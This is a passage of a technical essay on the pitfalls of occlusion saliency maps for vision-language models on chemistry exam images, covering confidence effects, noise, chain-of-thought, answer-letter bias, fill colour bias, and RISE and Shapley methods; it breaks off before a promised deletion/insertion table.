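The smaller peaks that Cui and colleagues found under chain of thought came with higher confidence, which shrinks peaks by itself. A short formula gives the size of this effect. If a square lowers the log-odds of an answer by $d$, and the answer's starting probability is $p$, the drop in log-probability is

$$S = \ln\left(p + (1-p)\,e^{d}\right)$$

On the local exam, the mean log-probabilities correspond to starting probabilities of 0.733 with the plain prompt and 0.931 with chain of thought. The formula gives the drops below, where a negative $d$ means that hiding the region made the answer more likely.

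| Loss in log-odds, *d* | Drop from 0.733 | Drop from 0.931 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| −1 | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.84 |

If occluding a region lowers the answer's log-odds by 1, the map shows a peak of 0.38 with the plain prompt and 0.11 with chain of thought. The peaks for the national exam are almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.12. In both cases the peak shrinks by a factor of about 3.4, although the region's effect on the log-odds is unchanged. The factor is smaller for strong effects, a little over 2 when the log-odds fall by 3, so a very large reduction in the strongest peaks would need another explanation.

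Suppressive effects also have an upper limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a log-probability cannot exceed 0, and hiding a region can raise the answer's log-probability by at most $-\ln p_{\text{full}}$, where $p_{\text{full}}$ is the answer's starting probability. Averaged over the local questions, this limit is 0.310 with the plain prompt and 0.072 with chain of thought. Supportive effects have no such limit, because a probability can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

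Because log-probability cannot rise above zero, fainter blue patches after chain of thought do not necessarily show that chain of thought suppresses distractors. A distractor may have lost its influence, or it may have as much influence as before while the log-probability has little room to rise. On the local exam, even if covering a square raised the answer's probability to 1, the log-probability would rise by only 0.072 on average.

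These calculations use averages, and individual questions vary around them. They show how much shrinkage to expect from confidence alone, not how much of the reported difference confidence explains. The team could find that out without running the model again, because the stored starting value and the drop give the probability at every position, from which they can calculate the log-odds. If the peaks were still smaller in log-odds, that would be evidence that the model depends less on single regions, but not that its dependence is spread more widely.

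### The largest of 900 values

The occlusion impact is the largest absolute value in the map, so noise alone can make it large. Suppose that no region of a picture matters and each value is random noise around zero. If the values are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 900 absolute values will typically be about 3.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. For the largest images in the dataset, which have about 8,000 positions, it will be about 4 times. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would thus give an average image an impact of about 0.17 and the largest images about 0.20.

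Overlapping squares share pixels, so neighbouring values are not independent and the true multiples will be lower, but they still grow with the number of positions. Noise alone therefore gives larger pictures a higher impact. However, the square has a fixed size, so it hides a smaller share of a larger picture, which lowers the impact. These opposing effects make comparisons between pictures of different sizes hard to interpret.

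Comparing two prompts on the same picture keeps the number of positions equal, but it doesn't remove the effect of confidence. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds under both prompts. The largest of 900 drops in log-probability would then be about 0.22 at a starting probability of 0.733, and about 0.06 at 0.931. Even if the picture had no effect on the model's answer under either prompt, the map would appear to have a sharp peak with the plain prompt and a low one with chain of thought.

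To measure spread, a researcher needs a quantity that stays the same when every value in the map shrinks by the same factor. One option is the effective number of positions:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum |S|\right)^2}{\sum S^2}$$

It equals 1 if a single position has all the influence and 903 if all 903 positions have equal influence. With the chemistry settings, a small detail lies under four overlapping squares, so a model that relied on one such detail would score about 4.

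Noise can also distort this measure. If four positions in a map have a drop of 1.0 and the other 899 contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the effective number is about 30, well above 4. If the four drops shrink to 0.1 while the noise stays the same, the effective number rises to about 440, although the model still depends on the same four positions. A map of pure noise would give around 575. Any claim that a model uses more of the image therefore needs an estimate of the noise and a cut-off that excludes values no larger than that estimate.

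### Fixed or regenerated reasoning

Chain of thought adds a second route from the image to the answer. The picture affects the reasoning, the reasoning affects the letter, and the model can also consult the picture again when it writes the letter. For an image $I$, the probability of answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write:

$$p(a \mid I) = \sum_r p(r \mid I)\; p(a \mid I, r)$$

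When the reasoning is fixed at the original text $r_0$, only the image in the last factor changes. The drop is then $\ln p(a \mid I, r_0) - \ln p(a \mid \tilde I, r_0)$, where $\tilde I$ is the image with the square covering the region, and it measures the region's direct effect on the final letter. When the model regenerates the reasoning, both factors change, and the drop measures the region's total effect.

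Suppose the answer C has a probability of 0.93 with the full image and the model's original reasoning. The researcher then covers an important bond in the image. If the reasoning stays fixed, the probability of C might be 0.92, a drop of 0.01 in log-probability. If the model generates new reasoning that gets the arrangement of the groups wrong and supports B, the probability of C might be 0.10, a drop of 2.23 in log-probability. Nearly all of the bond's influence, 2.22 out of 2.23, came through the reasoning text. The fixed-reasoning map would leave the bond almost blank, and a reader could easily conclude that the model had guessed.

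When Zhang swapped the scenes, answers followed the old reasoning rather than the new picture, which makes this pattern plausible for many mid-sized models. Keeping the reasoning fixed is still useful for testing whether a model checks its text against the picture before it answers.

Regenerating the reasoning measures what most people want to know, but the results are noisy. In their accuracy tests, Cui and colleagues put every question to the commercial models five times, with no square on the image. For local questions, the most frequent letter made up an average of 89.3 per cent of the answers from GPT-5-nano, which reasons before it answers, and 97.6 per cent of those from GPT-5. A map that compared one run with a square to one run without it would record some of this variation as the effect of the square.

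Sampling more chains of thought reduces the error, but slowly. If the true probability is 0.93 and the researcher estimates it from 10 chains per position, the standard error is about 0.08, as large as many of the effects a map is supposed to show. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 650 chains. At 200 tokens each, for 903 positions, that is nearly 120 million tokens for one map. Reading off the letter's probability at the end of each chain, instead of counting letters, helps only if the probability is still spread across several letters after the reasoning, and often it isn't. With few chains, none may end in the original answer, which gives an estimated probability of zero and an infinite drop in log-probability. The estimate then needs a correction like the one in prediction difference analysis.

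Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, gives the same chain every time for a given image, but it may not avoid the problem. The chemistry team used it for the models with downloadable weights. When two tokens are nearly tied, a trivial change in the picture can change which one the model writes, and everything after that token may differ. A large value in such a map may therefore mark a bond that the argument depended on, or a piece of blank margin whose occlusion changed "First" to "Looking".

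Measuring the total effect takes less compute with a coarser grid. Squares that don't overlap need 242 positions on an average local image, and running 10 chains at each position takes about 484,000 tokens. That is enough to find regions whose occlusion usually changes the answer, which are probably the ones worth finding. The fixed-reasoning map adds only 904 forward passes, and the difference between the two maps shows where the image influenced the answer through the reasoning text.

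### Letters and first tokens

When the score is the probability of the letter B, it reflects any bias the model has for or against that letter, as well as the option the letter stands for. A model might favour B, or whichever option comes second, whatever the question. One result in the chemistry study is consistent with this. When the team removed the text of the answer choices from the prompt, o4-mini lost 43.6 percentage points on the local exam, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 1.0 there and 3.3 on the national exam. Cui and colleagues suggest that the format of the choices had distracted Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Whatever the reason, it chose the correct letter about as often when it couldn't read what most of the letters stood for. B is also the correct answer slightly more often than any other letter in both exams, so a bias toward B would have slightly raised accuracy.

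A constant preference for one answer letter adds a fixed amount to that letter's logit. It cancels out of a log-odds drop if the occluding square changes only that letter's logit, but it does not cancel out of a log-probability drop. Suppose the evidence alone would give an answer a probability of 0.50, and a preference for its letter adds 2 to the logit, which raises the probability to 0.88. Covering a region that lowers the log-odds by 1 would then reduce the log-probability by 0.19, compared with 0.62 without the preference.

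The model's preference for a particular letter can also be stronger when it has less information. If covering the curve leaves the model unsure, it may default to that letter. If that letter was also the original answer, its probability hardly changes and the map makes the curve look unimportant; otherwise, the preference exaggerates the drop.

The usual remedy for this kind of bias is to rotate the options so that each appears once under each letter, and average the results. For one local image, this means four maps, or about 3,600 forward passes. In diagrams, though, the letters are often part of the picture. A titration curve with points labelled A to D would need new labels in the image, and the stereochemistry example has its options drawn as structures. Rotating only the text would make the prompt contradict the figure.

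The difference between raw and rescaled letter probabilities also affects the drop. If $m$ is the share of probability that goes to the four letters together, and $q_B$ is B's share among them, the drop in B's raw log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{p_B}{p'_B} = \ln\frac{m}{m'} + \ln\frac{q_B}{q'_B}$$

If a square lowers $m$ from 0.9 to 0.6, the first part of the drop is 0.41. The model may have been about to write that it couldn't read the figure, which is a sensible response to losing an important part of a diagram. A researcher who scores only the four letters can show this effect by drawing $m$ as a second map.

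The chemistry study scores accuracy using a standalone letter that a script extracted from the written response, but it computes the maps from the probabilities of the four letters. If a model opens with a sentence instead of a letter, its written answer can differ from the most probable letter, and the map would then explain an answer the model didn't give. Comparing the two answers on the uncovered image takes one extra run per question and catches the worst cases.

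### Noise between identical runs

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can slightly change the total. That order may vary with the hardware, the software version or the number of requests processed together. The same image and question can therefore give slightly different log-probabilities from one run to the next. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting meant to make repeated requests return the same result, though this is not guaranteed. The response also includes a code for the server's configuration, so users can tell when it changes.

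Rounding can noticeably change the measured log-probability. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only about two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.125 apart. If the software stores the final logits this way and the chosen letter has a logit of about 20, one rounding step changes the log-probability by about 0.035 at a starting probability of 0.733 and by about 0.009 at 0.931. Both changes are well above 0.001, the threshold Cui and colleagues used for counting two confidence values as tied.

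Running the uncovered image 10 or 20 times gives a quick estimate of this noise on a commercial service. Repeated runs are less informative on a researcher's own machine. The chemistry team ran the downloadable models locally, one question at a time, and repeated runs in that setup will normally agree to the last digit. Rounding errors still differ from one covered image to the next, but identical repeats can't reveal them. A better check is to recompute a few dozen positions in a more precise number format and measure how much the values change. A researcher who processes many squares together to save time should also include the uncovered image in each batch, so that both values in the subtraction go through the same arithmetic.

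### Which services return log-probabilities

By late 2026, this method could not be used on most of the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists log-probabilities among the settings that developers must leave out for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. For the previous generation, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to leave the setting out unless they turn reasoning off. They can't do that with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these three can still return log-probabilities for direct answers. Terra is the most relevant of the three because OpenAI recommends it for visual work such as comparing technical drawings. The method still can't be used with chain of thought, because log-probabilities are unavailable when the models reason.

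Older OpenAI models are less predictable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All of them returned the log-probability of the token they had written. But asking GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives caused a server error, although one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. This fault is a serious problem for occlusion because, if an occluding square makes the model switch from B to C, the response contains the log-probability of C but not that of B, which the researcher needs.

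OpenAI's API returns at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position. If a letter drops off this list, its probability is below 0.05, but the exact value is unknown. The map then gives only a lower bound on the drop in log-probability in the places where the occluding square had the greatest effect.

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced that Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why the newer models no longer did so, and was told that this was intended for all the 3.x models. J_Kvt had found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, but a user in another thread on the forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that the feature had stopped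 working on 2.5 as well. Anyone planning a study on a hosted model should probably check on the day that it still returns these probabilities, and finish quickly in case it stops.

Developers can use Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to doing this, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

Without log-probabilities, a researcher can still estimate the probability of an answer by asking the question many times and counting how often each letter comes back. Measuring a fall from 0.73 to 0.63 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 170 answers with the square and as many without it. A map with 903 positions would therefore need more than 150,000 requests, and it would still be too rough to show most of the smaller effects in a typical map. A model with downloadable weights gives every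 logit exactly and needs 904 forward passes for the same picture. Most detailed occlusion work will therefore have to use such models, even though they are not the ones most people want explained.

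## How the black square itself changes the model's answer

A researcher can only replace pixels in a picture, not delete them. The replacement pixels are called the fill. The drop in log-probability therefore combines the effect of hiding part of the picture with the effect of adding a black square.

Suppose $p_{\text{gone}}$ is the probability the model would give its answer if the region were truly missing. The drop then splits into two parts:

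$$S = (\ln p_{\text{full}} - \ln p_{\text{gone}}) + (\ln p_{\text{gone}} - \ln p_{\text{black}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the lost information and the second is the effect of the fill. Occlusion measures only their sum. A drop of 0.266 could come entirely from the lost information or entirely from the fill. It could also be a drop of 0.4 from the lost information, partly offset by the black square making the answer more likely. There is also no single correct value for $p_{\text{gone}}$. Averaging over plausible replacement patches, as prediction difference analysis does, gives one definition, and leaving the region out of the model's computation gives another.

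### Black squares on a bar chart

The fill causes the most trouble where its colour already means something. For example, a chart might have four black bars on white paper, labelled A to D. The bars are 56 pixels wide and 200, 260, 180 and 120 pixels tall. Asked which bar is tallest, the model reads the heights correctly and answers B. The table shows what happens when a researcher adds a black square 56 pixels on each side, the size used in the chemistry study.

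| Position of the square | Black square | White square |
|---|---|---|
| On the paper just above bar A | A looks 256 pixels tall, almost level with B | No change |
| On the top of bar A | No change | A looks 144 pixels tall |
| On the paper just above bar B | B looks 316 pixels tall | No change |
| On the top of bar B | No change | B looks 204 pixels tall, almost level with A |

With black squares, the map is red above A and blue above B, and the bars stay blank because covering a black bar with a black square changes nothing. A reader could easily conclude that column A supports the answer B and column B counts against it. With white squares, the top of B is red and the top of A is blue, as most people would expect.

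The black map is accurate in one sense, because the model's answer does depend on the white paper above A, which is evidence that A stops at 200 pixels. But people read a red patch as a place where the square hid something useful, and here the square added an extra piece of bar.

White squares also cause problems in chemical drawings. Skeletal formulas leave out the symbols for carbon atoms, so a line that ends without a label stands for a carbon with three hydrogens. A white square over the "OH" in a skeletal drawing of ethanol therefore leaves a valid drawing of propane, and the model has no sign that anything is missing.

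Black ink also has meaning in these drawings. A solid black wedge marks a bond that points towards the viewer, and many graphs use black squares as data points. Mid-grey is probably a better fill for black line drawings because it matches neither the ink nor the paper. However, a grey square still adds an object that wasn't in the exam.

### A flatworm becomes a crossword puzzle

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the systematic shift in a model's output caused by the fill, which they call missingness bias. They compared two image classifiers of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across the picture and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a token and processes the tokens as a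 set, so they could drop the tokens of the hidden patches and keep the rest with their positions.

In one example, the team blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, choosing the most prominent patches, the least prominent or a random set. The black squares made the photograph look a bit like a crossword, and ResNet-50 answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". ViT-S answered "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

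With half of each picture blacked out at random, across 10,000 photographs, ResNet-50 often gave one of a few unrelated labels, such as maze, crossword puzzle or carton. Its answers changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new labels had little relation to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. ViT-S usually kept its answer or changed to a related one.

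The team then tested how this affects explanations, using LIME, which repeatedly hides random sets of patches and estimates each patch's importance from the results. They made LIME explanations with eight fill colours, including black, white and pure red, and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The agreement score is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. With 196 patches in a picture, two random lists of 20 share about two patches, which gives a score of about 0.05. ResNet-50's lists agreed little more than random ones, which explanations made only with black would not have revealed.

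ViT-S's lists agreed perfectly, as they had to, because dropping a token involves no colour. A more informative test is to remove the top-ranked patches and measure how quickly the answer changes. ViT-S's answer changed faster when the patches came from its own LIME explanations than when they came from other models' explanations or random lists. For ResNet-50, random lists did about as well as its own explanations, because the black patches changed the answer wherever they were placed.

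Most current vision-language models encode images with a transformer, but researchers generally black out pixels rather than drop tokens. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues tested blacked-out pixels on a transformer, ViT-S. It showed much less bias than ResNet-50 on all three of their measures: how evenly the answers spread over the labels, how often they changed, and how closely the new answers related to the old. Dropping tokens worked better still. The ViT-S result is encouraging for anyone who uses black squares on a transformer, but it comes from photographs, which contain little black ink that a square could be mistaken for. It may not hold for images that contain more.

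Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour for every pixel gave much the same results as black for ResNet-50. Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half of their patches blacked out reduced the bias. However, retraining produces a different network, and a map of the new network may not explain the old one.

### When covering healthy tissue hides a tumour

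Transformers can still make serious errors when parts of an image are blacked out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a vision transformer that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", and does so even when only some of the relevant patches are left. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

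They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each label on clean and on masked images:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of clean images that the model labels $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked images that it labels $c$. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a model labels half of the clean scans healthy and masking raises that share to three quarters, the bias is 0.131. If masking doesn't change the share, the bias is 0.

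The proposed correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adds one linear layer to its outputs. If $z$ is the vector of logits for a masked image, the corrected logits are $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of constants. The team fits both on pairs of clean and masked images, so that the corrected answer for the masked image matches the model's answer for the clean one. They recommend fitting a separate layer for each masking rate, because the bias is usually worse when more of the image is missing.

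The results below are for brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis), averaged over masking rates.

| Method | Brain scans | CheXpert | BreakHis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average-colour patches | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Retrained on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Attention masks on hidden patches | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
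| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

If the brain-scan model had two equally common labels, an average bias of 0.118 would be like the share of "healthy" predictions rising from 50 to 74 per cent, and MCal would reduce that share to about 56 per cent. Retraining did better than MCal on the brain scans but worse on the other two datasets.

Attention masks (fourth row) stop the transformer from using the hidden patches, which is nearly the same purpose as dropping their tokens. Yet they reduced the bias only slightly on two datasets and made it worse on the third, which is surprising given the 2022 results for ViT-S. One possible reason is that the masking rates go up to fifteen sixteenths of the image. With so little visible, a model may fall back on one label regardless of how the rest was hidden. Medical scans also vary less than photographs, and Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody knows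 how this affects the bias.

The measure also has a weakness, because it counts any change in the shares of the labels as bias, yet "healthy" is a reasonable answer if the black patches cover a tumour. The team found that the shift persisted when they avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, so lost evidence can't be the whole explanation. MCal's training target has the same weakness. It rewards the layer for restoring the original answer even when the patches have hidden the evidence for it, which could shrink drops that an occlusion map should show.

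For a four-option exam question, MCal needs 20 parameters, 16 in $W$ and four in $b$. Applied to Qwen2.5-VL's whole vocabulary, it would need about 23 billion, three times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model itself has. Even the 20-parameter version would suit exam questions less well than scans, because "healthy" means the same thing for every scan, while the meaning of B changes with each question. MCal could correct a drift towards the letter B, but not towards whichever option a black square happens to resemble.

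ReCalX, another remedy applied to the model's output, is meant to correct the model's confidence rather than the shares of its labels. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* introduces it after showing that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that such explanations use. ReCalX is therefore relevant to log-probability maps, which depend on the model's confidence even when its answer stays the same.

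### From half the image to one square

These experiments hide far more of the image than one square does. One 16-pixel patch in the 2022 study covers about 0.5 per cent of a photograph, close to the 0.4 per cent that the black square covers in an average local chemistry image. But ResNet-50's answers were concentrated on "crossword puzzle" and "maze" when the photograph had about 98 patches. The medical study masked at least a sixteenth of the image, about 15 times the share that the chemistry square covers.

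A map made with one square therefore probably has only a small general shift towards certain answers. If blacking out half of a picture lowered an answer's log-odds by 3 through the fill alone, and the effect grew in proportion to the number of patches, one patch would lower the log-odds by about 0.03. At a starting probability of 0.733, this is a drop of 0.008 in log-probability. The effect may not be proportional, but Jain and colleagues also found less bias with very large patches. This suggests that part of the problem is the pattern made by many small squares, which a single square doesn't make.

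In the bar chart, however, a single square in the wrong place is enough to change the model's answer. Studies that count changed answers could also miss a smaller effect of this kind, which would still appear in a log-probability map.

Older vision-language models could already tolerate some black patches. In *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested three models from the LLaVA family after setting patches of the image to zero, which makes them black. They either chose the patches at random or took them from the prominent parts of the image or from the background. On AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, the models still got some answers right with 50 to 70 per cent of the patches blacked out.

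This may show that the models coped well with black patches, or that they weren't using much of the diagrams in the first place. Lee and colleagues suggest that a preference for certain answer options could account for some of the correct answers. Another of their experiments also suggests that damaging a picture has little effect on a model that was using little of it. They replaced the pictures in two benchmarks, one of them a set of mathematics questions, with pictures generated from captions, which lost many of the numbers and chart details. On the mathematics questions, LLaVA-1.5's score fell only from 24.7 to 22.9 per cent, while the stronger LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 61.8 to 37.0.

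Newer benchmark-wide tests also hide large areas of the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) blacks out the top half, then three quarters, then all of it. These areas are so large that we can't tell from the results how one small black square would change the model's answer.

### Softer and more natural fills

Blur adds no hard edges or new objects, and in the 2022 study it reduced ResNet-50's bias but did not remove it. However, blur hides less. With the settings Jain and colleagues used, people could still roughly tell what was in a photograph when all of it was blurred. On a line drawing, the same blur would turn a black line three pixels wide into a grey band with about a sixth of the original contrast. A small label would become unreadable, but the direction of a bond would still be visible. A pale region on a blur map may therefore mean only that the blur was too weak.

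Generated infill replaces the region with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) added an inpainting model, which fills gaps in pictures, to three explanation methods that had used grey, blur or noise. All three then did better at locating objects and on two other measures, and became less sensitive to their settings. The tests used photographs of objects and places, where the inpainting model can often fill the gap with grass or sky.

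Qiu and colleagues object that a convincing inpainted image may still differ from the classifier's training data, that inpainting is slow, and that the explanation then depends on what the inpainting model draws. The last objection is especially serious for chemistry. The inpainting model could plausibly fill a gap in a molecule with a different bond, which would give the vision-language model new evidence, possibly for another option. Every position of the square would also need its own inpainted image.

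Even a clean removal may not have the intended effect on a vision-language model. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests ten models on a small set of hand-picked images, edited mostly with the image-editing model Nano Banana 2 to remove an essential part. The models often reported the missing part as visible. If a model assumes a part is there because such things normally have one, infill will barely change its answer, and the map will be pale over a part the model still relies on.

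Qiu and colleagues prefer to keep the ordinary fill and give less weight to pictures that look unnatural. They train a second network to give each altered picture a score $s$ from 0, for an entirely grey picture, to 1, for one as natural as the original. For a sliding square, the adjusted drop in probability is

$$S^+ = p_{\text{full}} - s\,p_{\text{covered}}$$

This adjustment makes the drop larger when the picture looks less natural, which seems backwards for occlusion. If the probability is 0.80 both with and without the square, and $s$ is 0.9, the ordinary drop is 0 but the adjusted drop is 0.08. The map then shows a region as supportive even though the square had no effect on the answer. Multiplying the whole drop by $s$ would at least keep it at 0.

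The results for the sliding square are mixed. The deletion score tracks the label's probability as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and lower is better. With the adjustment, the score improved from 0.179 to 0.152 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, but it got worse in the other three combinations of classifier and dataset. The method looked better mainly on a second version of the score, which uses the same naturalness weights as the method.

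### Deleting visual tokens

Deleting tokens avoids the choice of a fill colour, but it is harder in a vision-language model than in ViT-S. Jain and colleagues dropped tokens before the attention layers, so the hidden patches could not affect the remaining tokens. In a vision-language model, deleting visual tokens after the encoder has run is too late, because the other tokens may already contain information from the hidden patches. Deleting patches earlier means changing the encoder. The researcher also needs the model's weights, and an image with missing tokens may be as unlike the language model's training data as one with a black square.

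Whole images are easier to delete because no part remains to carry the information. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept only one image in questions that came with several, to find out how often one is enough. They removed the other images' visual tokens but kept the text, the markers around every image and all the position numbers, so the model received the same prompt with empty slots.

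Besides turning the extra images grey, they tried two other ways to hide them. With grey images, 23 models recovered a median of 78 per cent of the accuracy gain from having all the images on questions that one image or the text alone could settle, but only 18 per cent on questions that needed several images. When images from other questions replaced the grey ones, the figures were 65 and 14 per cent. Deleting the tokens also reproduced the gap. The main conclusion therefore holds for all three methods, although the exact percentages depend on the fill. Occlusion maps need the same check, because a region that stays red under several fills is much more convincing than one that is red only under black.

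### Control squares and second fills

The simplest safeguard is to measure how much the answer changes when a black square covers only blank margin. On most exam figures, the grid already includes such squares, so these controls need no extra forward passes. Suppose 40 of them give an average drop of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The researcher can subtract that average from the whole map as an estimate of the fill's general effect. Before subtraction, chance alone could produce a drop of up to about 0.11 somewhere in a map of about 900 positions, so a drop of 0.08 on the curve would be weak evidence, but a drop of 0.266 would still stand out.

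Choosing a control requires judging what is irrelevant, and that judgement can be wrong. If the model responds to a scanner mark in the margin, a square that covers the mark is not a valid control. Jain and colleagues met a similar problem when they masked the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether a model still found the other objects. ResNet-50's list of other objects changed more than ViT-S's, which suggests that the black fill had an effect. But a person is also evidence that there is a skateboard nearby, so we should expect some change in both models.

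A square on blank paper also covers no ink, so it can't reveal the problem with the bar chart. To detect that problem, the researcher needs control squares close to the lines or a second map with a different fill. A second map doubles the computation, but one made with white squares would have shown the mistake on the bar chart.

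## Random masks and Shapley values, which hide several regions at once

No choice of fill helps when the answer appears in two places. Suppose a diagram shows a beaker giving off a gas, with the word "hydrogen" both beside the tube and in the caption, and the question asks which gas it is. The model gives the correct option a probability of 0.95 when at least one label is visible, but only 0.25, no better than a guess, when both are hidden. A single moving square hides only one label at a time, so the probability never falls and the map is blank at both labels.

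A graph with a key causes the opposite error. To say which metal dissolves fastest, the model needs both the steepest line and the key that names it, and it guesses if either is missing. Hiding either one lowers the log-probability by 1.34, so the map counts the same loss twice.

| | Two labels, either is enough | Line and key, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both visible | 0.95 | 0.95 |
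| Probability with one visible | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Probability with neither visible | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Drop from hiding one region | 0 | 1.34 |
| Sum of the two drops | 0 | 2.67 |
| Shapley value of each region | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sum of the Shapley values | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the two regions. The method hides both, reveals them one at a time, and credits each with the resulting rise in log-probability. In the beaker diagram, the label revealed first gets the whole 1.34, while in the graph, the region revealed last does. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each region 0.67 in both images, so the credits add up to the full 1.34.

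The drawback of a Shapley map is that it gives a spare copy and an essential part the same value, 0.67. The one-square map shows 0 for the copy and 1.34 for the essential part, so it's worth making both maps.

Neither situation is unusual. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two parts of an object may be redundant, and that a piece of background may matter only together with an object. A larger square would hide both labels if they were close together, but not if they were at opposite ends of the image. Testing every pair of squares takes a lot of computation. The 242 non-overlapping squares on an average local chemistry image form 29,161 pairs and about 2.3 million groups of three, so people usually hide random combinations instead.

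### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind, randomized input sampling for explanation (RISE). They designed it for image classifiers.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with a probability of one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with gradual transitions between kept and hidden cells, and cut out an image-sized piece at a random offset. This is the mask.
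3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that the hidden parts fade to black.
4. Run the model and record the probability of the label.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, then average the masks, weighting each by the probability it produced.

For a pixel $\lambda$, with $N$ masks $M_i$, the result is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $f(I \odot M_i)$ is the label's probability with mask $i$ applied, $M_i(\lambda)$ is how visible pixel $\lambda$ is under that mask, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the pixel's average visibility across masks. The pixel's saliency is roughly the average probability of the label when that pixel is visible.

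RISE finds both labels on the beaker. The probability is 0.95 whenever either label is visible, so each label gets a value of 0.95. Blank paper gets 0.775, the average over all masks, because at least one label is visible in three quarters of them. In the graph, the line and the key each get 0.60 and blank paper gets 0.425. The contrast with the paper is 0.175 in both images. Blank paper never gets zero, so only the contrast is meaningful, and a suppressive region appears slightly darker than the background.

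In one of the paper's examples, ResNet-50 detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which suggests that the network had seen few black sheep in training.

The main drawback is the number of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, about nine times as many forward passes as the chemistry map needs. Random sampling also makes the maps grainy, and background noise remained in some of the paper's examples. In the beaker diagram, with masks that either show or hide each cell completely, 900 masks would leave random variation of about 0.03 in the value of blank paper, and 8,000 would leave about 0.01. Part of this variation arises because the formula divides by the expected visibility, so a patch that happened to be visible more often looks brighter. Dividing by the actual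 visibility would roughly halve the variation without extra passes.

Exam diagrams are harder than photographs because the model may need many details at once. If it needs five, only one mask in 32 shows them all, and each detail then scores only 0.022 higher than blank paper. With 900 masks, that difference is about twice the random variation. Keeping 80 per cent of the cells would show all five details in a third of the masks, but it would hide both beaker labels together in only 4 per cent, so the best setting for details needed together works poorly for redundant ones. The grid is also coarse, since each of its 49 cells would cover about 176 by 90 pixels on an average local chemistry image, five times the area of the black square.

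### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two scores for comparing maps without asking people where the model ought to look. For both, the pixels or regions are first ranked from most to least important according to the map. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the label's probability against the share of the image removed, with the most important parts removed first. Lower is better, because removing important regions should make the probability fall early. The insertion score is computed the same way, but starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so higher is better.

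Suppose the beaker image has four equal regions. A and B contain the labels, and C and D contain nothing useful. One map ranks them A, B, C, D. Another wrongly puts C ahead of the second label and ranks them A, C, B, D. The columns show the probability after removing or restoring each number of regions.

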